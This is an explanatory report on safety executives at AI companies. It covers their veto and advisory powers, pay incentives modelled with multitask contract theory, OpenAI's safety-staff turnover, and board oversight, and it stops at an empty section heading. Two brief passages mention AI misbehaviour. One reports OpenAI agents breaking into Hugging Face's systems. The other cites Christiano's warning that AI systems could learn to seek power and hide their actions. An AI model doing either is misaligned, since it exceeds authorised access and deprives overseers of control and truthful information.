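# Safety executives in AI companies: their power, their incentives and their effect on decisions

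## What safety executives do and what company leaders are rewarded for

A safety executive is a senior manager whose main duty is to limit harm from a company's products or operations. The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, including OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (maker of Claude), employ safety executives alongside chief executives and product heads whose success shows in user numbers, revenue and a rising share value. Banks, oil drillers and aircraft makers have had comparable positions for longer. In all these industries, people dispute whether safety executives change what a company does or mainly reassure outsiders. Much depends on how much power the executives have and on what the company rewards them and its other leaders for doing.

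### The two jobs

Safety executives' titles vary more than their duties do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, lists a head of safety systems and a head of preparedness among the people who may propose changes to the rules, along with the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer and the general counsel. Anthropic has a responsible scaling officer, named after its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules linking model capabilities to safeguards. The closest long-studied counterpart is the chief risk officer, who oversees risk across a bank. *When Do You Need a Chief Risk Officer?* (Stewart, 2026) cites a survey by the trade magazine Bank Director, which found that 54 percent of banks have one and that 81 percent of respondents said the officer reported directly to the chief executive. One risk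 officer Stewart interviewed described part of the work as "credible challenge", which means stepping back from a proposal and asking whether it is the best way.

In the weeks before an AI company releases a model, the safety work is mostly testing, writing and argument. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's rules for testing dangerous capabilities and deciding what safeguards they require. Under these rules, staff run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. They send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The panel either judges whether the model has crossed a threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, or asks for slower and more expensive checks, such as attacks by human experts or laboratory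 studies.

If the model has crossed a threshold, a second document, the Safeguards Report, follows. It covers how severe harm could happen, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The panel can then recommend release, more testing, stronger safeguards or different terms of release. OpenAI's Astra model went through a version of this process in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company first thought the model might reach Critical, the framework's top level, in cybersecurity. After more evaluations, it concluded that the model had reached that level and required stronger safeguards.

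The head of preparedness is responsible for most of the evidence in this process. According to OpenAI's job posting *Head of Preparedness*, the job includes running evaluations, modelling how harm might occur, designing safeguards and making sure that test results "directly inform launch decisions". *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so details of the sequence may have changed. OpenAI's statement from that November, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), still requires a model to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees and another before it reaches the public.

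Anthropic organizes the work around Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it adds a separate analysis. Internal experts draft each report, colleagues check it for weaknesses, and the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer approve it. Under the version of the Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026, the officer is also responsible for approving relevant development and deployment decisions, checking major contracts against the policy and receiving staff reports of possible violations.

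A chief executive's job is wider than a safety executive's. It includes safety, but also raising money, choosing which products to build, hiring senior staff and setting release dates. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone they designate makes the final decision to release and accepts any remaining risk. The chief executive has to weigh safety against the rest of the job, and the safety executive's task is to argue for safety in those decisions.

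### Powers, in rising order

How hard a safety executive can press depends on what happens after they object.

| Power | What the officer can do | What the chief executive can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Give an opinion before the decision | Ignore it |
| Be heard by the board | Put the opinion to the directors in person | Go ahead, knowing that the directors have heard the objection |
| Delay | Hold a release until a test, report or repair is complete | Go ahead once the work is complete |
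| Veto subject to override (a weak veto) | Refuse a release | Overrule the refusal, and answer for doing so |
| Veto without override (a strong veto) | Refuse a release | Persuade the officer, change the product, or find a new officer |

OpenAI's advisory group has only the first of these powers. It makes recommendations, which the leadership can accept or reject. Advice can still influence a decision, particularly when it comes before a launch date is fixed and customers hear about it. Tom Jasper, the chief operating officer of a North Dakota bank, told Stewart that risk officers should join a decision at the beginning, not rubber-stamp it at the end.

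A hearing before the board matters because directors can overrule the chief executive. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's board, can demand reports from the leadership, and the board can reverse a decision. But when OpenAI set up the committee's present role, it arranged for "company leadership" to brief the committee on major releases. If the executives who want a release also present the case against it, the safety staff may not get to make that case themselves.

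People often gain the power to delay a release without anyone granting it. When a company's rules require a finished report before release, whoever writes the report gains some control over the timing. OpenAI's rules deny its advisory group this power. Leadership can decide without the group's participation, and the group has no ability to "filibuster". OpenAI's governance framework also commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but how much this restricts the company depends on the person who judges what is acceptable.

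Anthropic's text comes closer to giving the responsible scaling officer a veto. The chief executive and the officer together make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the plans that depend on it. Read literally, the clause lets either of them stop a plan by refusing, though it contains no procedure for a disagreement between them. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk other developers already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects directors, must also approve the report. How much the officer's approval matters also depends on who holds the post and who could replace them, which at Anthropic involves its founders.

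All of these powers depend partly on budget and staff. An officer with a strong veto but no testers would have little to base a refusal on, while an adviser with a large team and ample computing time can produce findings that are awkward to ignore. OpenAI's leadership decides what resources the framework gets, appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. Anthropic's officer oversees whether the policy has enough resources. The resources involved are large enough to fight over. Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent. Control of staff can be just as contentious. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

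### Salary, equity and the other rewards

OpenAI offered its head of preparedness $555,000 a year plus equity, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, warned applicants that it would be "a stressful job", as Fortune (2025) reported. The posting also mentions performance bonuses for eligible employees. Employment is at will, so OpenAI can end it at any time, and the company reserves the right to change pay based on individual performance, "team or company results" or market conditions. OpenAI can therefore adjust this executive's pay according to how well the company is doing, even though the executive's work may slow the company down.

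An executive's salary changes little with any single decision, but a company can more easily tie a bonus to particular results. Many companies calculate the bonus from a scorecard, which is a list of weighted measures. How much the scorecard influences an executive's effort depends on the weights and on how well the company can measure each duty. Safety is hard to score because a company can't count the accidents that didn't happen. Some companies pay part of the bonus years later (deferral) or take it back if harm comes to light (clawback), so that the reward depends on more than one year's results.

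Equity means shares, options or similar claims that gain value as the company does. For founders and chief executives, it is usually worth far more than salary. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, received a package of about $18 million in 2025, including roughly $654,000 in salary and about $13.3 million in shares and options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A safety executive usually holds the same kind of equity as everyone else in the company, but much less of it than a founder. If a delayed release lowers the valuation, the person who asked for the delay loses money along with the colleagues who opposed it.

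Equity also gives its holders a reason to be cautious, because a disaster could ruin the company. This incentive is weaker for harm to outsiders. A share cannot fall below zero, so once the company is ruined, further damage costs shareholders nothing. The harms that AI companies write their safety rules for could far exceed the damage needed to ruin a company.

Pay is not the only reward. Promotion depends on the person or body an executive reports to, who can also set their pay or dismiss them. Outside job offers make it less risky for an executive to object, though leaving may mean giving up unvested equity. Helping products ship on time may improve a safety executive's reputation with colleagues, while having objected may improve it with researchers and regulators. Investors, customers and recruits judge chief executives, and many of them closely follow which company's model is ahead.

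### Growth, profit and the public benefit corporation

"Profit-maximizing" is therefore a loose description of what these leaders pursue. For years OpenAI and Anthropic spent more than they earned, and investors covered the difference in the hope of growth. Leaders in that position gain from whatever raises the next valuation, such as a stronger model, faster revenue growth or enough computing power to train a successor. Anthropic's finances have since improved. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi on the prospectus for the company's stock market listing, puts its cash flow for the first half of 2026 at plus $3.9 billion and its commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion. Those commitments are hard to meet unless revenue keeps growing fast, so the pressure to release models is unlikely to end once the company makes a profit.

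Both companies also have a legal form that permits aims besides profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's full name as "Anthropic, PBC", for public benefit corporation. OpenAI's operating business took the same form in 2025, under the control of the OpenAI Foundation. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance investors' interests with promoting a wider good. Under the statute, directors must also consider the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. The directors decide how to weigh these interests, and only shareholders can sue over the balance they strike.

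A board can therefore hold back a profitable model for the public's sake with less legal risk than the board of an ordinary company. This legal form does not require the board to do so, and it gives a safety executive no powers. Listing on a stock exchange adds pressure to deliver profits, which ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) predicted would test Anthropic's commitment.

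### What counts as changing a decision

A safety officer changes a decision if the company would have decided differently with the post empty and everything else the same. A delay after an officer objects does not prove that the objection caused it, since the product may have been unfinished anyway, or a regulator, a rival or a recent accident may have moved the chief executive. In its November 2026 statement, OpenAI said it was holding back models like GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It had also tightened its safeguards after July, when its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's stated reason does not show whether any particular safety official changed the decision.

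Safety executives can also influence decisions without leaving a record of it. A product team that expects an objection may drop a risky feature before anyone writes a memo, so the record contains only agreement. Having a safety executive may also lead managers to police their own risks less, because someone else now has that job. Comparing companies with and without safety executives can mislead in either direction, because companies do not appoint them at random. A cautious company may create the post because it is already cautious, and a troubled one because it has just had an accident.

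Outsiders see little of the arguments inside AI companies. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four research organizations would work with it as "embedded assessors". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that none of them has access to the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees whom it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Better evidence of a safety executive's influence would be a dated plan, a written objection to it and an outcome that differed from the plan, or a comparison across many companies over many years. Such a comparison is possible in banking but not yet in AI.

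Four questions make cases from such different industries comparable:

1. **What power did the officer have?** The table gives the scale, and control of money and staff belongs in the answer.
2. **Who could remove them?** A veto is worth less if the person it frustrates can dismiss its holder.
3. **What did the company pay the officer and the chief executive for?** This covers equity and prospects of promotion as well as the bonus formula.
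4. **Which decision came out differently?** A good answer names the decision and gives some evidence of the earlier plan. Where nobody can name one, the officer may have achieved nothing, or may have worked by deterrence, and the first three answers help in judging which is more likely.

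## How a pay score shifts an executive's effort

A company that wants fast growth and safe products usually asks the same people to deliver both, and its bonus formula measures growth more accurately than safety. Economists call this the multitask problem. When one duty is easier to measure than another, paying for the first draws effort away from the second. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) gave the problem its standard mathematical form. One of its examples was a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics argued that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill the tested material, and that a flat salary would be better. The model shows when the critics are right, and it also applies to executives.

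### One executive with two duties

Suppose an executive divides effort between product work, e₁, and safety work, e₂. Both numbers start from what the executive would do with no bonus. Zero therefore means the usual amount, and a negative number means less than usual. The company pays b₁ for each unit of product work and b₂ for each unit of safety work. Effort costs the executive time and strain, worth

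cost = (e₁² + e₂²)/2 + k·e₁·e₂

The squared terms make each extra unit of effort harder than the last. The number k, between 0 and 1, measures how much work on one duty makes work on the other harder. At k = 0, a heavy week of product work makes safety work no harder, while near k = 1, each hour spent on one takes about an hour from the other. This is a simple case of Holmström and Milgrom's more general model, and *Bonus Culture* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2015) uses the same formula for effort.

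The executive chooses the efforts that make b₁·e₁ + b₂·e₂ minus the cost as large as possible. At that point, one more unit of either effort earns exactly what it costs:

b₁ = e₁ + k·e₂

b₂ = e₂ + k·e₁

Multiplying the second equation by k and subtracting it from the first leaves b₁ − k·b₂ = (1 − k²)·e₁. The same step the other way round gives the second effort, so

e₁ = (b₁ − k·b₂)/(1 − k²)

e₂ = (b₂ − k·b₁)/(1 − k²)

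The minus sign in the last line is the multitask problem. If the company raises the product bonus and leaves the safety bonus alone, safety work falls. With k = 0.5 and a product bonus of 1, the results are:

| Safety bonus (b₂) | Product effort (e₁) | Safety effort (e₂) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | −0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

A safety bonus half the size of the product bonus only offsets the product bonus's pull away from safety, so the company gets no more safety work than it would with a flat salary. A larger safety bonus increases safety work but reduces product work. A scorecard that includes safety, like those at Transocean and Boeing, therefore does not necessarily make executives more careful as a whole.

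### When the company cannot measure safety

The example assumes that the company can see effort, but in practice it sees a measure that also reflects luck. A bonus based on that measure makes the executive's income uncertain. Most people want extra pay for bearing that risk, so the noisier the safety measure, the more a safety bonus costs the company. If the measure carries no information about effort, the company should set b₂ to zero, which leaves only the product bonus rate to adjust.

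Let B₁ and B₂ be the value to the company of a unit of product work and a unit of safety work. The best product bonus is then

b₁ = (B₁ − k·B₂)/(1 + rσ²(1 − k²))

Here r is the executive's dislike of risk and σ² is the noise in the product measure. If product work were the only duty and its measure were perfect, the company would pay the full value of that work, B₁. The formula subtracts k·B₂ for the safety work that the bonus displaces.

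With k = 0.5, no noise and both kinds of work worth 1 per unit, the best product bonus is 0.5. A bonus of 1, the full value of product work, would be no better than a flat salary. The executive would do 1.33 more units of product work and 0.67 fewer of safety work, a net gain of 0.67, but the company would have to pay the executive 0.67 more to make up for the added effort. If safety work is worth twice as much as product work, the best product bonus is zero, however accurately the company can measure sales.

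Holmström and Milgrom derive a stronger version of this result for duties that compete for the same hours. Their example is a contractor remodelling a house. The owner can easily check whether the work finishes on time but can't write courtesy or attention to detail into a contract. If the job is worthless without that care, the best contract is a flat fee, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk, because any bonus for speed would lead the contractor to focus only on speed. They use this to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely reward timely completion, while commercial construction contracts often do because commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality.

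A company can therefore encourage a duty that it measures badly by paying for it anyway or by weakening the rewards that compete with it. Holmström adds in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), that companies also use rules as a substitute for pay. A rule that no model ships before its safety report is complete prevents anyone from skipping the report to gain a week, whatever the bonus formula, but only if someone can enforce it against the people who want to ship.

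The company can also split the work. Holmström and Milgrom consider two equally able workers and a large number of small tasks. They find that the employer should give one worker the tasks that are hardest to measure, with weak incentives, and the other the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives. This is an economic argument for a separate safety executive on a nearly flat salary. But they warn that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can divide work, because producing output cannot always be separated from maintaining its quality. For example, a product head who picks a launch date also decides how long the testers have. The company therefore has a reason to weaken the incentives in the product head's bonus even if it has a safety executive.

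Competition for talent makes it harder for a company to weaken its performance bonuses. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, companies cannot observe talent directly, so they attract talented people with large bonuses, which are worth most to those who expect to perform well. Each company raises its bonuses beyond the level that best balances the work they reward with other work. Bénabou and Tirole conclude that this shifts effort away from long-term investment, risk management and cooperation. A cap on bonuses can restore the balance, but companies may get round it by relabelling the bonus as salary or offering other rewards. If one AI company weakened its product bonuses and its competitors did not, it would risk losing its best product leaders to them.

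### Why a clean record is weak evidence

When accidents are rare, a company learns little about how good its safety work is by waiting to see whether one happens. Suppose a severe accident has a 2 percent chance of happening in any year, and good safety work cuts this to 1 percent. The chance of four years without an accident is then 0.98⁴, or 92.2 percent, if the work is poor, and 0.99⁴, or 96.1 percent, if it is good. A board that began with even odds on whether the work was good should, after those four years, put the chance at 0.961/(0.961 + 0.922), or about 51 percent. It would need about 108 years without an accident to reach 75 percent.

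An accident is more informative, but not conclusive. If one happens in the first year, the board should lower its estimate of the chance that the executive did the job well from 50 percent to 33 percent, so it would still run a one-in-three risk of punishing good work.

The low yearly risk of an accident also limits what deferral and clawback can do. Holmström favours longer waits before executives can cash in their shares, because information that arrives late can then affect their pay. But if the company holds back a bonus for four years, poor safety work that carries a 2 percent yearly risk of an accident has only a 7.8 percent chance of causing one before the bonus is paid.

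Near misses would give a board more evidence about an executive's effort. In his lecture, Holmström uses an insurance example to show which facts should affect a reward. If precautions change the chance of a burglary but not the amount the burglar takes, the insurer should charge the customer a fixed sum for any burglary and cover the rest, because the insurer can't learn anything about the precautions from the size of the loss. By the same reasoning, if only luck separated a near miss from a disaster, a board should judge the executive equally harshly for either.

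Many companies instead count minor injuries, which happen often enough to give a figure every quarter. Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, examined 17 years of data on the total recordable incident rate, a standard measure of workplace injuries per hours worked. They found that the injuries occurred almost entirely at random and that the rate had no discernible association with deaths. They concluded that using the rate to compare companies, projects or teams is statistically invalid in nearly every practical circumstance. A bonus tied to it therefore mostly rewards luck. An AI company that scored its executives on completed tests or blocked requests would need to know whether those counts were related to severe harm.

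An executive can also improve a number without improving what it is meant to measure. A manager can lower an injury rate by preventing injuries or by discouraging people from reporting them. Holmström recounts that head office at the American bank Wells Fargo measured branch managers' sales daily, and that some managers opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. The sham accounts brought the bank about $2.6 million, but it paid $185 million in penalties and lost far more from the damage to its reputation.

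### Rewarding A while hoping for B

Management scholars described the problem before economists modelled it. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a 1975 article, collected cases in which organizations pay for one kind of behaviour and then complain about not getting another. In one case, an insurance company's claims division wanted accurate payments and tracked accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Underpaid customers complained but overpaid ones usually didn't, so new staff soon learned the office rule, "When in doubt, pay it out!"

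Kerr thinks such schemes arise partly because managers are fascinated by simple, quantifiable standards and partly because some parts of a job are much more visible than others. His list of common follies includes hoping for quality while rewarding people who ship on schedule with defects, and hoping for candour while rewarding people who agree with the boss. He also suspects hypocrisy in some cases, where the organization may be getting the behaviour it wants despite its public statements. A company that talks about safety but promotes people for launches may have designed its rewards badly, or it may value launches more than safety.

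Others have defended some of these schemes or doubted that pay has so much influence. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, argue that organizations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that rewarding one while hoping for the other can be sensible. An AI company could use this argument to defend rewarding product leaders for growth and relying on professional norms and a safety office for the rest, but the defence is only as strong as those norms and that office. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) criticizes later research on accounting and control for treating measurement and pay as enough to produce the behaviour a company wants, while neglecting the other ways companies can influence staff. Holmström complains that Kerr offers few alternatives to a bad bonus, and the work on rules and job design tries to provide them.

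### Promotion, reputation and shares

Holmström's career-concerns model explains why managers have an incentive to work hard even without a bonus. At the start, nobody knows how able a manager is, including the manager. Employers see results, which combine ability, effort and luck, and use them to judge ability when deciding the next salary or promotion. Managers therefore work hard to look able. Employers expect this effort and allow for it, so a manager who slacked off would look less able than they are. The incentive is strongest while a manager's reputation is forming and weakens as their record grows longer. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected mathematical errors in the published model and found that its results were qualitatively unchanged.

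Career incentives create the same multitask problem, because future employers can see a successful launch but not an accident that never happened. In the earlier equations, ambition adds to b₁ even when the scorecard sets it to zero. Holmström notes that career incentives can be strong enough to make financial ones unnecessary, or so strong that staff waste effort pleasing their superiors. Companies can weaken career incentives by basing raises and promotions more on seniority.

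Equity also adds to b₁, and the gap between what shareholders and outsiders stand to lose can be large. Suppose an accident would destroy a company worth $500 billion and do $2 trillion of harm to other people. Safeguards that cut the yearly risk from 2 percent to 1 percent would reduce expected losses by $5 billion a year for shareholders and $20 billion a year for outsiders. If the safeguards cost $8 billion a year, shareholders would lose money on them even though society as a whole would benefit. The courts can't close the gap, because a bankrupt company can't pay $2 trillion.

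In the formula for the best product bonus, B₂ is only the value of safety to the company. A company that solves its own multitask problem perfectly will therefore still pay too much for growth from everyone else's point of view. Bénabou and Tirole make the same point about their model, where harm to consumers, taxpayers or the environment strengthens the case against high bonuses. Shareholders bear the cost of smaller accidents if the company has to pay for the damage, so equity protects better against an ordinary product failure than against a catastrophe.

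### The safety executive's own incentives

Rewards can also push safety executives toward too much caution or too little. Kerr's example of doctors shows how they might become too cautious. A doctor who tells a sick patient that they are well risks guilt, embarrassment and a lawsuit, while one who tells a well patient that they are sick risks much less and may gain a regular customer. Doctors therefore tolerate many false diagnoses of illness to avoid a few missed ones. Similarly, if a safety executive approves a model that causes a disaster, investigators can trace the approval to them, but if the executive blocks a model that would have been harmless, the people it would have helped never find out.

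Inside the company, though, a blocked release is highly visible. The chief executive sees the lost revenue at once and usually controls the safety executive's pay, promotion and continued employment. A simple calculation shows how the two pressures combine. Suppose an accident would do 50 times as much harm as a smooth release would do good. Blocking the release is then right whenever the chance of an accident is above 2 percent. But the executive also has a career to consider:

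- If blame for an accident would hurt the executive 200 times as much as the chief executive's displeasure, the executive gains by objecting at any risk above 0.5 percent, and will block some releases that should go ahead.
- If blame would hurt only 10 times as much, objecting pays only above 10 percent, and the executive will approve some releases that should not.

The ratio falls because the accident may come years later, after the executive has left, and because colleagues who also approved the release will share the blame, whereas the chief executive's displeasure is immediate and falls on the safety executive alone. The safety executive therefore seems more likely to comply too readily when the chief executive alone decides their future, and to be too cautious when regulators, courts or the press can single out the person who signed. Access to the board may help, since it gives the safety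 executive someone else to impress.

Safety executives may also judge their own work too kindly. Kerr observes that companies seldom find out whether a new management programme was worth the money, because the staff who would evaluate it are often the ones who persuaded the company to buy it. OpenAI's head of preparedness has a similar conflict, because the job includes both designing safeguards and running evaluations.

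### Where the model falls short

People who take safety jobs often care about safety, and the model allows for this. Holmström and Milgrom assume that people do some work without being paid extra for it, and may enjoy it up to a point. If an executive would do 3 units of safety work on a flat salary, the −0.67 in the first row of the table means they would still do 2.33 units, which may be plenty. Bénabou and Tirole also assume that altruism, company spirit or pride in a job well done drives the work that nobody measures. But both models treat this motivation as fixed. A safety bonus might weaken it by turning a duty into one more target, and the models don't account for that effect.

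The duties may also help each other. Better testing tools can make both product and safety work easier, which makes k negative. At k = −0.5, a product bonus of 1 with no safety bonus raises safety effort by 0.67 instead of lowering it. The sign of k probably depends on timing. Months before a launch, making the model reliable may serve both aims, but in the last week testers and product staff compete for the same time.

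Holmström and Milgrom thought their model was best suited to pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, in businesses where profit builds up from steady effort. But much of a senior executive's effect on safety comes from a few large decisions, such as whether to release a model. An executive can work long hours on safety all year and still give way on the most important of these decisions.

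## OpenAI: the safety posts and their holders, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026 OpenAI had several senior safety posts at the same time, and almost all of them changed hands or disappeared. The superalignment team studied how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. The safety systems group builds and tests safeguards for the company's models, and the head of preparedness oversees tests for dangerous capabilities. The seven-person mission alignment team promoted OpenAI's stated aim of making advanced AI benefit all of humanity, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. A dash in the table marks a detail with no clear public answer.

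| Post | Holder | Time in post | Reported to | Reason given for leaving | Next job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-leader of Superalignment | Ilya Sutskever, co-founder and chief scientist | July 2023 to May 2024 (10 months) | — | A project that mattered to him personally | Co-founded Safe Superintelligence |
| Co-leader of Superalignment | Jan Leike | July 2023 to May 2024 (10 months) | — | Disagreement with leaders over priorities | Anthropic |
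| Head of preparedness | Aleksander Madry | October 2023 to July 2024 (9 months) | — | OpenAI reassigned him | Research on AI reasoning at OpenAI |
| Head of preparedness | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Mid-2024 to spring 2025 (about 8 months) | — | Wanted to return to hands-on work | Intern on an OpenAI healthcare team |
| Head of preparedness | Dylan Scandinaro | From early 2026 | — | | |
| Head of safety systems | Lilian Weng | Until late 2024 | — | Wanted to try something new | Co-founded Thinking Machines Lab |
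| Head of safety systems | Johannes Heidecke | 2024 to July 2026 (about 2 years) | — | — | — |
| Interim head of safety systems | Saachi Jain | From July 2026 | Mia Glaese | | |
| Vice president of research and safety | Mia Glaese | From July 2026 | Mark Chen, chief research officer | | |
| Head of mission alignment, then chief futurist | Joshua Achiam | September 2024 to July 2026 (22 months in the two posts) | — | No single incident | Safety work outside the major AI companies |
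| Head of ethics | Chloé Bakalar | Until August 2026 (under a year) | — | — | — |

The column on reporting lines is mostly blank because OpenAI seldom announces whom its safety executives answer to. For most of these people, outsiders can't tell who decided their pay and promotion.

The table leaves out Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams and left in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). On July 9, Chang (2026) reported in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* that one of OpenAI's top safety and policy executives would leave on July 24. The unnamed executive could be Agarwal, Achiam or Heidecke. Achiam fits best, since AInauten's *OpenAI's Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026) describes a career in safety, mission alignment and policy strategy, and a departure planned for later in July. Heidecke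 fits less well because news of his exit came out only on July 10.

The preparedness post was vacant for a long time. After Quiñonero Candela moved, OpenAI put safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, the panel that reviews test results, which Agarwal then chaired. The company advertised for a new head of preparedness in December 2025 and hired Scandinaro from Anthropic a few weeks later. OpenAI kept the post in the following summer's reorganization, according to Jackson Chen's 2026 Engadget article, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*.

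OpenAI kept releasing models during the vacancy, but other people had taken over the work, so the releases are weak evidence about whether the post matters. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Heidecke's job, for example, included the preparedness evaluations. The vacancy shows that OpenAI could run its tests without a separate head of preparedness. Nobody outside the company can know whether such a head would have objected to a release that went ahead.

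### Superalignment and the 20 percent promise

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023 and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling superintelligent AI. The company promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by that date, spread over the four years. A safety team at an AI company needs a budget for computing power as much as for salaries, because its researchers learn mostly by training models and experimenting on them.

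The promise covered a fixed amount of computing power, so the team's share of the company's total would shrink as OpenAI bought more. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023, used 100 in the first year and doubled its use each year after. The team's 20 units, spread evenly over four years, would give it 5 a year. That would be 5 percent of the company's use in the first year and about 0.6 percent in the fourth.

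People familiar with the team's work told Fortune in May 2024 that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for processors and that it never received even the promised amount. By then both of the team's leaders had resigned. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as reported in The Verge's *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken 'a backseat to shiny products'*. He also wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for some time, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team that month.

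Both accounts warrant some caution because Fortune's sources were anonymous and Leike soon joined a competitor. But the accounts agree, and Altman did not dispute Leike's complaint, replying that Leike was right that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI could have settled the matter by publishing how much computing power the team had used.

Superalignment had no power over releases, so its influence depended on its research findings, and its research depended on computing power that other executives controlled. The public promise of computing power did not change this, because it had no delivery schedule and no outside body to check delivery, and leaders could break it by refusing individual requests. Leike's case is among the better documented ones because he named what his team lacked, which can be compared with the figure in the promise.

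### The board dismisses Altman and takes him back

Unlike Leike, Sutskever sat on the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, and the board could dismiss the chief executive. On November 17, 2023, he and three other directors dismissed Altman, stating that he had not been consistently candid with them. Fortune (2024) reported that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, also played a role in the dismissal, and she had reportedly written Altman a private memo beforehand.

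Altman's dismissal lasted five days. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many of them also expected to sell shares in a deal the crisis had put at risk. Sutskever signed the letter too and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had removed him, including Sutskever, gave up their seats.

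People still disagree about how much the dispute had to do with safety. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for the new board and concluded that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, a director who lost her seat, later said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a board that can't rely on what it is told about safety has reason to distrust the chief executive, even if it has no concerns about a particular product.

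The case shows the limits of formal power more clearly. The directors had the legal right to remove Altman, and none of the people who reversed the decision had a legal right to reinstate him. Employees and Microsoft won because they could leave the board in charge of a company with few staff and little money. A safety executive whose authority depends on the board's support may not be able to rely on it under similar pressure.

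The directors also weakened their own position by giving the public almost no explanation and by failing to secure a successor whom the staff would accept. A better prepared board might have prevailed. A board that only delayed a product would probably face much less resistance, because hundreds of people are unlikely to resign over a release that slips by a month.

### The Safety and Security Committee

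OpenAI's later arrangements give directors a way to stop a release without removing the chief executive. The company set up the Safety and Security Committee, with Altman as a member, in May 2024, two weeks after Sutskever and Leike resigned. Altman left the committee that September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. OpenAI announced that the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it agreed with California's attorney general that the committee could halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds allowed the release.

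That amounts to a strong veto. The members do not depend on Altman for promotion, so they are better placed to object than anyone in the table. Their weakness is that they are part-time directors who rely largely on briefings from the company's leadership, and they can stop a release only if they learn of a problem in time.

In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and this committee. He had been on OpenAI's technical staff from 2017 to 2021 and was advising the US government on technology. A day after his appointment he warned that rapid progress could soon cause a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" (Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*). He argued that AI systems may soon automate AI research, with each generation speeding up development of the next, and that training by reward and punishment could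 teach these systems to seek power and hide what they are doing. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he named slowing development as one possible response by companies.

Christiano added that he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's practices by joining, and that the world should judge developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify. He can vote on the Foundation's board but is a non-voting observer on the commercial company's board. His technical knowledge should make it harder for executives to reassure the committee with a weak briefing. He would also find it awkward to approve a risky release without explaining why, because he has stated his views so publicly. But one expert member does not give the committee its own testers, and a company under pressure over safety has reasons other than better oversight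 to appoint a well-known critic.

### The reorganization of July 2026

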